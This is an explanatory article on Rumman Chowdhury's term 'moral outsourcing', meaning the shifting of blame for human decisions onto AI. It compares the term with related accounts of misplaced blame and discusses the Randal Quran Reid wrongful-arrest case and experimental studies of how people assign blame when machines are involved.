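# Moral outsourcing: Rumman Chowdhury's term for blaming AI for human decisions

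## What does Chowdhury mean by "moral outsourcing"?

Moral outsourcing is the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury's term for shifting responsibility for human decisions from people to a machine. She introduced it in 2017–18, while she led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture. She now uses it mostly when discussing companies that blame artificial intelligence for layoffs and headlines about AI systems that go wrong.

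Suppose a health insurer buys software that scores claims. A manager sets the score below which the company will refuse to pay and tells the clerks to stick to it. A patient whose claim scores just below the cut-off calls to ask why it was refused, and a clerk tells her that the AI turned her down. The clerk has left out the manager who set the cut-off, the executives who bought the software and the developers who chose the data behind the scores.

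The clerk's answer is partly right about what caused the refusal. The score helped to cause it, and so did the cut-off, the purchase and the clerk's own keystroke. But moral responsibility requires more than helping to cause an outcome. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* ties the notion to human action, with its intentions and consequences. Philosophers usually ask whether the person had some control over what happened and could have known what would follow, so the clerk may deserve very little blame despite helping to cause the refusal. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome to those it affects. The insurer owes the patient an explanation even if everyone on its staff acted reasonably. Liability is the legal duty to compensate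 for harm or bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. For example, a manufacturer may have to pay for the damage a defective product does, however careful it was.

Chowdhury came to AI from political science, where she built statistical models of human behaviour. Accenture hired her around 2017 as its first global lead for responsible AI. Her team built a Fairness Tool, which picks out sensitive variables such as age, gender and race and adjusts for them in a statistical model. She described it "not as a decision maker, but a decision enabler", according to SiliconANGLE's *Meet the social scientist ushering in an era of ethical responsibility* (2019). The same view lies behind moral outsourcing, that software may inform a choice but people make it. She later led AI ethics at Twitter, co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that involves the public in testing AI systems, and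 became US Science Envoy for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Rumman Chowdhury*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she has been a fellow.

### Where the phrase comes from

Chowdhury's earliest dated use of the phrase is in the title of a Forbes article published on 13 October 2017, "Moral Outsourcing: Finding the Humanity in Artificial Intelligence". TED hosts a talk of hers, "Moral Outsourcing: Humanity in the age of AI", dated 8 June 2018. Class Central's catalogue entry *Moral Outsourcing* lists a keynote of the same name from her Accenture years, published by the Linux Foundation. In a 2023 interview for Signal, Chowdhury told John Battelle that she had coined the phrase in a TEDx talk "some years ago". Unless she gave that talk well before TED's date, the Forbes article came first by about eight months.

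Other people had used the phrase "moral outsourcing" before Chowdhury. It appears in the subtitle of *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog whose references to recent events date it to 2013. The blogger used it to mean letting someone else make a moral decision on one's behalf, and admitted to doing so with people who knew more about diet, the environment or fair trade, while checking their reasoning from time to time. The blogger considered machines a harder case, because even a system that outperformed people 99.99% of the time might fail in the remaining cases in ways nobody could predict or limit, as when two simple pricing programs bid against each other until a book about flies cost $23 million.

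The phrase also appears in writing about religion. A Kirkus Reviews critic, reviewing the sociologist Phil Zuckerman's *Living the Secular Life* (December 2014), wrote of living ethically "without any moral outsourcing", meaning without handing one's conscience over to a faith.

Chowdhury did not coin the phrase, but its use for misplaced blame seems to be hers. The Oxford blogger applied it to people who leave a decision to someone else by taking the default course, and held that they are still responsible. In Chowdhury's usage, people make the decision themselves and try to shift the responsibility. One reader who commented on the blog came close to her meaning, applying the phrase to governments that hire private military firms and so answer for less. The metaphor suits the older sense better, because a company that outsources its payroll has another company do the work. In Chowdhury's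 cases, people have already made the decision, and the machine they blame cannot, in her view, hold responsibility, so the only thing that shifts is the public's idea of who should answer.

### From cogs in a machine to "AI did X"

Chowdhury has explained the term differently on different occasions. At an Accenture event in San Francisco in February 2019, the interviewer Jeff Frick raised a common complaint about big technology companies, that everyone does a little piece of the work and the pieces add up to something nobody set out to build. Chowdhury replied, in theCUBE's *Q&A* (2019), that she called this moral outsourcing, "because we feel like a cog in a machine". She said technologists ask themselves who they are to question the system, or assume that it will crush them anyway. SiliconANGLE summarized her point as each person passing responsibility on to the whole.

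The "machine" in that answer is a company or an industry. Nobody blames an AI system or talks about software as if it were a person. The engineers do the outsourcing, and they sound more resigned than cunning. Chowdhury's remedy was therefore to empower them to speak their minds and act on an ethical conscience.

By 2023 the machine had become a literal one and the company had become the culprit. Moral outsourcing, Chowdhury told Battelle, is "literally when companies intentionally use this language to anthropomorphize AI", so as to push responsibility for their decisions onto "this alleged machine". To anthropomorphise a machine is to describe or design it as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. Her argument runs in four steps:

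1. A company talks about its AI system in human terms, with personal pronouns or with verbs such as "thinks" and "decides".
2. Listeners come to see the system as the one that made the decision.
3. The choices of the engineers and product managers drop out of view.
4. Responsibility appears to rest with the machine, and nobody presses the company to answer.

She calls this a slippery slope, but some of the steps are less likely than others. Sailors have long called ships "she", so Chowdhury goes too far when she says people have never talked this way about any other technology. Sailors do this without blaming ships for shipwrecks, so pronouns alone probably don't lead anyone to the second step. Saying that an AI "decided" something is likelier to. The third step doesn't follow logically from the second, because two parties can both be to blame for one harm. A listener might believe that an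 AI system made a decision and still blame the company that let it, much as people blame a hospital for hiring an unqualified surgeon. Whether listeners let the company off in practice is a question for experiments.

Her example in the same interview was of engineers building facial recognition who, as she recalled it, told her that they didn't really know what the system did and that it was making the decisions. She called this "deeply untrue", since people program the technology to optimise for certain outcomes. The engineers were partly right, because someone who trains a neural network often cannot trace how it arrives at a particular match. But people chose what to train it for and which faces to train it on, and judged it good enough to use, and those are the decisions an arrested man would want someone to answer for. The engineers, who called the system "it" throughout, also based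 their excuse on ignorance at least as much as on human-like wording.

Chowdhury compared AI to a car. If a car crashes into a wall, she said, the fault lies with "the person building it or driving it", and the same is true of AI. The comparison gives a good reason not to blame the machine, but it doesn't show how to divide the blame among the people involved. In a car crash, the manufacturer is at fault if the brakes were faulty, and the driver is at fault if he was drunk. With AI there are at least three candidates: the developer who builds a system, the deployer who puts it to use, and the operator who works with it or supervises it at the time. In the insurer's case, these might be a software firm, the insurer and the clerk. Chowdhury also spoke of "who is responsible, and who is liable" as though the moral and legal questions had the same answer. They may not, because a company could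 persuade newspapers to blame its software and still lose in court.

### Does it have to be deliberate?

Read literally, the 2023 definition covers only what companies do on purpose. Moral outsourcing would then be very hard to establish, because an accuser would need evidence of what a company's staff intended when they chose their words. The definition would also exclude several of Chowdhury's own cases, since the cogs in her 2019 case had no strategy and the facial recognition engineers may have believed what they told her.

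Geoff Nielson, who interviewed Chowdhury in 2026 for Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Killing Free Will*, thought the obvious motive for human-like wording was commercial, because a product that seems human is more engaging and people use it for longer. If he is right, the shift in blame is a side effect that companies may welcome, but not the reason for the wording. Chowdhury replied that it serves the companies very well, which is consistent with either motive.

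People with nothing to gain also write this way. In a sympathetic article about Chowdhury's warning, SiliconANGLE's reporter credited her Fairness Tool with taking on "the responsibility of calling attention to potential inequities", presumably without trying to hide anything. It is therefore more useful to define moral outsourcing by its effect, as describing a decision in a way that puts a machine in the place of the people who made it. Intent makes a case worse and also affects the remedy, because a careless writer needs a better habit, while a company that does this deliberately needs a regulator.

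Chowdhury's 2026 examples fit this broader definition better than her own earlier one. When an AI system goes wrong, she told Nielson, headlines read like "AI model erases company database", whereas people would say that any other product had failed. If a server caught fire and data was lost, nobody would report that the server had deleted it. Headline writers have no obvious interest in protecting the company. She still holds that companies benefit from this framing and encourage it by designing chatbots to produce phrases like "I think", "I'm sorry" and "I understand". She hears more of this language from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, than from its rival OpenAI, and she dismisses Anthropic's work on the welfare of AI systems as theatre.

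Her preferred wording, "This product failed", is imperfect because it also has a thing as its subject and names no one. But when a product fails, people know to ask who made it, who sold it and whether they tested it. On the podcast Future Around & Find Out, also in 2026, she put it more bluntly, with a person as the subject: "you built a thing that was broken and flawed".

In that interview, Chowdhury described a second harm of moral outsourcing. In 2019 and 2023 she had objected that it lets the people responsible escape blame; she now adds that the phrase "AI did X" frightens everyone else. She says people imagine something bigger and smarter than themselves that has arrived to wipe out every job, and it doesn't occur to them that they could object to a specific decision by a specific company. She argues that naming the people responsible gives listeners back some agency, as well as someone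 to hold accountable. The episode's title, listed on Audible as *AI doesn't do anything. We do*, summarizes her view.

The slogan "We do" covers two different situations. In a layoff, it is true because somebody chose the outcome that people complain about. When an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision) erases a database, it may be that nobody chose that outcome. People chose to release the agent, to give it access and perhaps to skip the backup, and Chowdhury allows that the command may have been badly specified or the safeguards incomplete. Those are human decisions that people can answer for, but they are decisions to run a risk. Blame for running a risk depends on what the person knew and what precautions they could have taken, so applying the slogan to the database requires an argument.

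### "AI is taking jobs"

Chowdhury's longest-running example of moral outsourcing is work. In the 2018 talk she objected to anger at machines for taking jobs from humans, when companies had bought the machines and cut the jobs. She also criticised technologists who say they were only doing their job. The themes of 2019 and 2026 were therefore both present early on, and mostly her emphasis has changed since. In 2026 she repeats that people, not AI, are to blame for layoffs. Hello Monday's *The Myth of AI Taking Your Job* (2026) introduces her with the line that people, not AI, decided to reshape work.

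Companies now cite AI as a reason for cutting jobs. Amazon did so when it cut 14,000 corporate jobs, as the presenter of the London School of Economics programme *Will AI free us from work?* noted.

That is the employer's own account, and it cannot show how many of those people would have kept their jobs without AI. Employers also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. "We are becoming more efficient with AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are down", but a company that fears public anger about automation may keep quiet about it. Announced layoffs also leave out the people a company would otherwise have hired.

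The speakers on the LSE programme thought that AI has some real effect on jobs. One said that technology replaces some jobs, changes the vast majority and creates others, such as data scientist, that did not exist before in their current form. The presenter had no doubt that some jobs are being replaced. These are judgements, not measurements, and they do not establish the cause of any particular layoff. But they are hard to reconcile with the phrase "the AI layoff lie", from the Future Around & Find Out chapter list, if it means that AI had nothing to do with the cuts.

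Chowdhury's claim does not require denying that AI can cause layoffs, because causing something is different from being responsible for it. Suppose a company lays off half its customer-service staff because a chatbot can handle half the calls. AI is a cause of those layoffs, since without it the staff would still be there. But the managers made the decision, and they could have shortened hours, moved people to other work or answered the phone faster instead. Suppose a second company lays off the same number because it is losing customers, but tells the press that AI made them redundant. Its statement about the cause is false, regardless of who is to blame. Both companies have used AI to draw attention away from a decision, but only the second has lied about its reasons.

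Labour statistics can therefore help show whether employers are telling the truth, but they cannot prove Chowdhury right or wrong about who is responsible. Responsibility depends on how much choice the managers had. A defender of the first company could argue that if every competitor cuts its costs with AI, a firm that refuses may go under, and all its jobs would be lost. This is a serious argument for the layoffs and might even justify them, but the managers still made the decision, not the chatbot, and the employees may still ask them for their reasoning. Being responsible for a layoff does not necessarily mean having done wrong, which is easy to miss when every example of moral outsourcing is about blame.

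### Who else uses the term

The term has spread mainly through talks, podcasts and the press, often with Chowdhury as the guest. Kenan Malik used it in his June 2023 Observer column *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (Malik, 2023), which is about blaming machines for human decisions. The Life with Machines podcast episode *Can We Fix AI Before It's Too Late?* describes it as the question of why people blame AI instead of its creators. That is faithful to Chowdhury's meaning, but it leaves out the employers and insurers who buy the AI.

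Academic use of the term has drifted from Chowdhury's. *The risk of moral outsourcing* (Hassen, 2025) defines it as the delegation of ethical decision-making to AI, which is also the sense used in the 2013 Oxford post. The paper argues against the practice on philosophical and social grounds, including that AI systems lack consciousness. A hospital that lets software choose which patients to treat first, and openly accepts the blame for every choice, fits Hassen's definition but not Chowdhury's. Her standard example is an employer that draws up its own list of redundancies and then blames AI, without having delegated any ethical decision to it. Both senses can apply to the same case, as they do at the insurer. The more of a decision a company hands to software, the more plausible it sounds when a clerk tells the patient that the AI turned her down.

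## How does it differ from other accounts of misplaced blame?

Moral outsourcing resembles four other accounts of how blame for harm ends up in the wrong place: the computer as scapegoat, the problem of many hands, agency laundering and the moral crumple zone. The five differ over who shifts the blame, where it lands, whom this protects and whether anyone has to intend it.

### The arrest of Randal Quran Reid

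On 25 November 2022 Randal Quran Reid was driving to his mother's home when police pulled him over on an interstate highway in Georgia. Fortune (2023) reported that they told him he faced charges in Louisiana, a state he says he had never visited. He spent six days in jail because a detective in Louisiana had relied on a false match from facial recognition software.

Malik's column on moral outsourcing centered on this case. He argued that human decisions did more than AI to put Reid in jail, and listed the people who made them: those who built and trained the software, those who deployed it, those who accepted the match without question, those who got a warrant by citing "a credible source", and those who would not reconsider when Reid protested.

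Reid's *Complaint for Damages* (2023), which he filed in a federal court that September, fills in the list. It gives only his side, but he attached police records to it. The crime was the purchase of designer purses worth more than $12,500, with a stolen card, at a shop in Metairie, near New Orleans, in June 2022. On Reid's account, people then or earlier made at least nine decisions that led to his six days in jail:

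1. The company Clearview AI built a search engine that compares a face with images gathered from across the internet, and sold it to police. It warned users that results were "indicative and not definitive" and that they had to verify identities themselves.
2. The Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office, which covers Metairie, signed a contract with Clearview in 2019. Reid alleges that the sheriff set no adequate rules or training for using the software.
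3. A detective accepted Reid as the match for a man in the shop's video.
4. The detective looked up Reid's driving-licence photograph and thought that it fitted too, but did not check where Reid had been on the day.
5. In a sworn affidavit, the detective attributed the identification to "a credible source" and left out the software.
6. A judge signed the warrant the same day, although the affidavit contained nothing about who or what the source was.
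7. Police in Baton Rouge relied on the identification to get a second warrant, for a similar theft.
8. Officers in DeKalb County, Georgia, arrested Reid although he told them that the warrant was a mistake.
9. The sheriff's office asked Georgia to hold Reid, and looked at the match again only on the sixth day, after his lawyer had supplied photographs and video.

The sheriff's office withdrew its warrant that day. The thief was 30 to 40 pounds heavier than Reid and did not have Reid's mole.

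The licence photograph was a weaker check than it sounds. Facial recognition software picks out people who look like the suspect, so an innocent person it selects will often resemble the suspect to a detective too. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union, make this point in an article on fourteen known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches. Asking whether Reid had been in Louisiana would have been a better test, because the answer did not depend on his face.

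Malik's list is sound, except perhaps for its last entry. The officers at the roadside could not have found the error by checking Reid's identity, because he was the man named in the warrant. The people best placed to reconsider were in Louisiana. Malik also left out the judge. His statement that everyone arrested after a false match was Black is out of date, since Yu and Wessler's list includes some white people, though most of the people on it are Black.

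Reid's lawsuit later moved to a federal court in Louisiana. In May 2025 he accepted $200,000 from the sheriff's office, which admitted no fault, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error leads to $200K*. Because he settled, no court decided how to divide the blame.

This doesn't fit the idea of moral outsourcing well. In Chowdhury's usage, people blame a machine for a decision that humans made, whereas the detective presented a machine as what sounded like a human informant. Yu and Wessler accuse police in Maryland of similar concealment in the case of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail. In a third case, that of Angela Lipps, police acknowledged errors in their own investigation, according to Lacsina's *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. None of these police forces seems to have blamed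 AI in court.

Moral outsourcing occurs afterwards, when other people describe what happened. Biometric Update's headline links the arrest to a "facial recognition error" and doesn't mention the detective, although the article names him. Fortune said the lawsuit was about misuse of the technology "by a sheriff's detective". Malik was writing about public debate over AI, so his criticism applies to headlines like Biometric Update's. It doesn't describe what the sheriff's office did, which some of the other ideas describe better.

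### The computer as scapegoat

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as computers took over important work, fewer people would answer for the resulting harm. She described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates them for machine learning.

One of the barriers is the computer as scapegoat, her term for blaming a computer instead of the people answerable for a harm. Once people have found one explanation for a harm, she wrote, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated". This mistake is easy to make because computers now do jobs once held by people in positions of responsibility, and people still blame whoever or whatever does the job. She compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the injury but has no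 intentions.

Nissenbaum described nearly the same idea two decades before Chowdhury. In her account, anyone can shift blame onto the computer, and this protects the people who should answer for what the computer does. Those people need not have planned it, since she allowed for genuine puzzlement as well as deliberate evasion.

Cooper and colleagues also anticipated much of what Chowdhury told Battelle in 2023 about human-like language. They wrote that developers and commentators who call a system intelligent imply that it acts on its own and can deserve blame. They even objected to the phrase "accountable algorithms", which is popular with people who want more accountability, because an algorithm cannot owe anyone an explanation.

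Like moral outsourcing, scapegoating fits the headlines about Reid better than it fits the affidavit, because a scapegoat has to be visible and the detective kept the software hidden.

### Many hands, and a developer's disclaimers

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a part. The phrase comes from the political scientist Dennis Thompson, according to the New England Board of Higher Education's *A Tech Blame Game*. Nissenbaum applied it to software, which teams of engineers assemble from other teams' components to run on hardware made by others. Cooper and colleagues point out that machine learning adds more hands, because developers now reuse whole trained models as well as code.

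Nissenbaum observed that the most noticeable cause of a harm is often some distance from the decision that led to it. In Reid's case the most noticeable people were the officers who pulled him over, but the detective had sworn the affidavit in another state four months earlier. Baton Rouge police said they had "trusted the information" from Jefferson Parish and did not know what methods had produced it. That may be true, and it is how an error passes through several offices without anyone feeling responsible for it.

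Blame can be misplaced without anyone shifting it. It may fall on no one, or on whoever is most visible, and everyone else who contributed benefits. Chowdhury's 2019 remark about technologists who feel like cogs in a machine fits this pattern better than the idea of the computer as scapegoat.

A long list of decisions can make the problem worse if each decision gets an equal share of the blame. If nine decisions put Reid in jail, a ninth of the blame is too little to trouble anybody. But the people on the list had very different amounts of control and knowledge. The detective's share is much larger than the Georgia officers', because he controlled the checks and the affidavit and could have found out that Reid was in Georgia. The officers had an apparently valid warrant and no way of knowing where the name on it came from.

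Clearview's share is harder to judge, and Nissenbaum's remaining two barriers are both relevant to it. She noticed that programmers treat "bugs" as a fact of nature for which nobody is at fault. Cooper and colleagues add that this excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because even a well-made model will get some cases wrong. A facial recognition company can fairly say that false matches are unavoidable, but police can still avoid jailing people because of them. Buyers have less excuse for not preparing for an error when it is predictable. Reid's complaint quotes the New York police department's rule that a match does not by itself justify an arrest, and New Orleans police require other examiners to review each match.

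The last barrier is ownership without liability, where a software company profits from a product but disclaims responsibility for it in the terms of service. Clearview's terms gave no guarantee of accuracy and left verification to the customer. Reid's complaint correctly treats these terms as a warning that the sheriff's office ignored, but the company also used them to make sure that somebody else would be held responsible for a false match. The complaint named only the detective and the sheriff as defendants.

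### Agency laundering

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham begin with a case that doesn't involve computers. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but she fears angering its teachers. She hands the decision to a committee she knows will vote for abolition. When the teachers complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

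She has laundered her agency, meaning that she has obscured her responsibility by having a process act in her place. According to Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), someone does this when all five of these conditions hold:

1. They are morally responsible with respect to some domain, such as a department's curriculum.
2. They ensure that something or someone else (a process, person or entity) has some causal responsibility within it.
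3. They ascribe morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that other party does, either openly or by implication.
4. By involving the other party and ascribing those qualities to it, they obscure how far they themselves caused what happened.
5. Because of this, they fail to account adequately for events in the domain for which they are morally responsible.

The failure to account separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Suppose the head of department expects the same vote but sets up the committee because she believes in democratic decisions. The committee may still hide some of her influence, but she owes her colleagues only an explanation of why she set it up, and she can give an honest one.

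Reid's allegations fit this definition closely. The detective was responsible for whom he accused under oath. He let the software supply a name, and he ascribed reliability to the software by calling it "a credible source". A judge reading those words would probably have pictured an informant who recognised Reid, rather than a computer's suggestion that the detective had barely checked. The judge therefore never got the explanation needed before signing a warrant. If the detective had written "facial recognition software suggested this man, and I have no other evidence", he would still have done poor police work, but he would not have laundered anything, and the judge might have refused to sign.

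In agency laundering, the people responsible protect themselves by shifting blame onto someone or something else, not necessarily a machine. When the ride-hailing company Uber raised fares at busy times, its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering because Uber designed the system that defined those busy periods and set the fares.

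The head of department acts deliberately, but the definition does not mention intent. Rubel and colleagues apply it to Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target people in a category called "Jew hater". Facebook responded that algorithms had created the category and that it had never intended such a use. Rubel and colleagues accept that Facebook may have been only negligent, but argue that it still laundered whatever responsibility it had by pointing to the algorithm instead of explaining what happened. Laundering is therefore easier to prove than moral outsourcing under Chowdhury's 2023 definition, which depends on the company's intent. An accuser has to show what the company was responsible for and what it failed to explain, and both are often on record.

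### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also move in the opposite direction, from a technological system to a person. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the name to a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because a worker had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room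 showed this. The operators had to infer the water level in the steam generators from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators had made serious mistakes. But managers had known about the pipe problem for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. The designers had also given the operators misleading instruments. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant too, yet its report still contrasted "human failures" with equipment that was good enough.

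No single person shifts the blame in this case. Managers and officials issued statements, reporters wrote headlines, and the control room's design had already made the operators look like the cause. Elish writes that a person can become a crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally".

The detective in Reid's case had too much control to be a moral crumple zone, even if he was not the only one at fault. He had twelve days between getting the case and swearing the affidavit, and he chose its wording himself, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had minutes to act on misleading instruments. He does resemble a crumple zone in that others placed the responsibility on him. Clearview's terms left verification to him as the user, and after the arrest a deputy chief at the sheriff's office wrote that staff had known from the start that they needed further evidence before seeking a warrant. If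 Reid is right that the office had no proper policy or training, the deputy chief's account understates the fault of the people in charge. The Georgia officers would fit the idea much better if the public had blamed them for the arrest.

### Why "blame a human" is not enough

The table compares the five ideas.

| Idea | Who shifts the blame? | Where does it land? | Who is protected? | Is intent needed? |
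|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outsourcing | Companies, and anyone who repeats their language | The machine | The people who made the decision | Yes in Chowdhury's 2023 definition; no if defined by effect |
| Computer as scapegoat | Anyone looking for an explanation | The computer | The people answerable for it | No |
| Problem of many hands | Possibly nobody | No one, or the most visible person | Everyone else who contributed | No |
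| Agency laundering | The responsible person or organisation | A technology, committee or other process | Whoever does the laundering | No |
| Moral crumple zone | Managers, officials and reporters, helped by the system's design | The nearest human operator | The system, and those who built and run it | No |

Moral outsourcing shifts blame to the AI and the moral crumple zone shifts it to a human operator, but both can protect the developer and the deployer. A company can also use them together. Suppose the health insurer from the earlier example tells a patient that the AI refused her claim. When a regulator investigates, the insurer says that a clerk reviews every refusal and should have caught the mistake. The patient blames the software and the regulator blames the clerk, but neither blames the manager who had told the clerk to stick to the cut-off.

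This matters for Chowdhury's remedy, which is to make people the subject of the sentence again. "A clerk wrongly refused the claim" does that and is still misleading. Her car-crash comparison, which blames the builder or the driver, runs the same risk, because drivers are easier to find than builders. A rule that requires a human to approve whatever an AI system recommends also mainly supplies someone to blame if that human has no time to check and no authority to disagree. A better remedy is to ask who had enough control and information to prevent the harm, starting with the people who decided how much of each the operator would get.

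### What Chowdhury's term adds

Moral outsourcing is largely a new name for the computer as scapegoat, but a good one. "Ownership without liability" appeared in few newspaper columns, whereas Malik could explain "moral outsourcing" to Observer readers in five words, as "blaming machines for human decisions". Chowdhury also directs attention to ordinary wording, so anybody can notice that a headline has an AI system as its subject without access to contracts or affidavits.

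Chowdhury's term also covers a case that agency laundering cannot, in which a company falsely blames its layoffs on AI that had nothing to do with them. Rubel and colleagues' definition requires the technology to have played some part in causing the outcome, and Nissenbaum's comparison similarly begins with a bullet that hit someone. With layoffs, blaming AI that played no part may be one of the more common kinds of misplaced blame.

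The older ideas are more useful for deciding who should be held responsible. In Reid's case, by the definition of agency laundering, the detective failed to account for himself when he used the words "a credible source". Elish's idea is a reason to ask what training he had before blaming him alone, and Nissenbaum's last barrier is a reason to look at the terms on which Clearview sold the software.

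## Does blaming the AI take blame off people?

Chowdhury argues that when AI is described in human-like terms, nobody holds the company to account. Researchers have tested several of the claims about human behavior behind this argument, and the results only partly support it. People who hand a task to a machine may be judged a little less harshly when it goes badly, and many people behave worse when a machine acts for them. But participants in these experiments usually blame the humans as well, and the evidence that wording alone shifts blame is weak.

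### Do people who delegate to a machine escape blame?

After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, ticket prices at its rival Lufthansa rose sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. This did little to calm the public, and the head of Germany's cartel office, Andreas Mundt, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether he was right.

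The researchers recruited 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a bonus for somebody else. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. They set an amount for each possible case without knowing what the decision-maker had done.

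After a bad outcome, participants gave an average of €0.85 to someone who had relied on their own answers and €1.30 to someone who had relied on the algorithm. When the choice was between their own answers and another person's, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. Feier and colleagues concluded that machines may help people avoid punishment.

The evidence for this is thin. All of these averages are rewards, so the "punishment" was a smaller reward. The published version, by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), reports a separate test for each gap but no test of whether the machine's 44-cent gap is reliably larger than the human delegate's 10-cent gap, which is the comparison that matters. People who used the algorithm also got 32 cents more after a good outcome, although that difference could be due to chance. Participants may have approved of using the algorithm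 whatever the outcome.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. According to *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), Gogoll and Uhl found in 2018 that observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a person. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (2025) describes six studies with 3,935 British participants, who thought less of people who used AI for a task than of people who did it themselves. They judged AI use most harshly for personal tasks such as love letters and apologies. Nobody was harmed in those cases, but they suggest that people can see using AI as a fault in itself.

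When an AI system causes harm, people seem willing to blame several parties at once. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total, who blamed both developers and users heavily. If a system's explanation showed that it had discriminated by race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the machine. Their blame for the machine depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame machines at all, and those who did blamed it as much as they blamed the humans. The studies varied the explanations and the harm, but not whether a machine or a person made the decision, so they can't show whether the humans would have been blamed even more without the AI.

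Research on driving is also mixed. In a 2020 study by Awad and colleagues, participants blamed an automated car less than the human driver when both made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. Awad's result fits the moral crumple zone better than moral outsourcing, because the person at the wheel takes the larger share of the blame.

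Nguyen and colleagues went on to ask where blame goes when people can no longer put it on the AI. They had 199 Americans act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror used almost exactly the reasoning Chowdhury worries about, giving the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and seeing no reason to blame the company separately, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

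The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Three jurors who had started with identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript went in different directions:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
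| Juror B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B kept the other three shares in proportion and scaled them up to total 100%. Juror C raised the victim's and the user's shares and lowered the company's. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. Many of those jurors did roughly what Juror B did, but in 26 answers the victim or the user received a larger share than scaling up can explain.

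This complicates Chowdhury's remedy, which is to get people to understand that a machine cannot be responsible. Nguyen and colleagues told their jurors something very similar, and the jurors often blamed the customer or the injured person.

These results probably conflict in part because the researchers asked about blame in different ways. Nguyen's jurors had to make their percentages add up to 100, so anyone who blamed the AI had to give other parties a smaller share, whereas Lima's participants could blame everyone heavily, and often did. The results may also depend on who else is involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding a careless developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. People seem to shift blame from one human to another more readily than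 between humans and machines. Severity may matter too, since Lima and colleagues found that users attracted more blame as the harm seemed worse. The harm in Feier's experiment was a missed bonus, so the 44 cents of leniency may not carry over to a harm as serious as a wrongful arrest.

### Do people use AI in order to shed responsibility?

People may behave worse when they delegate to a machine, even if they don't mean to shift responsibility onto it. The largest changes in behaviour come from experiments that Köbis and colleagues published in Nature in 2025. Participants reported the result of a die roll and could earn more by lying about it. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. That fell to about 75% when they wrote the rules for a machine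 to follow, around half when they chose the data to train it on, and fewer than 16% when they only had to give it a goal. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* reports that a second experiment, which made delegation optional, produced very similar results among those who delegated.

Participants delegated to a machine in all three versions, so using a machine cannot by itself explain why honesty fell from 75% to below 16%. The versions differed in how explicit participants had to be in order to cheat. Someone who writes a rule to report a six whatever the die shows will almost certainly notice that it is a lie, while someone who sets a vague goal can leave the details to the machine. In the same institute's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, was asked whether participants were aware of their moral responsibility. She answered,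 "Yes, absolutely", and added that delegation makes people's moral compass easier to ignore. If she is right, participants found it easier not to think about their responsibility, rather than believing that it had passed to the machine.

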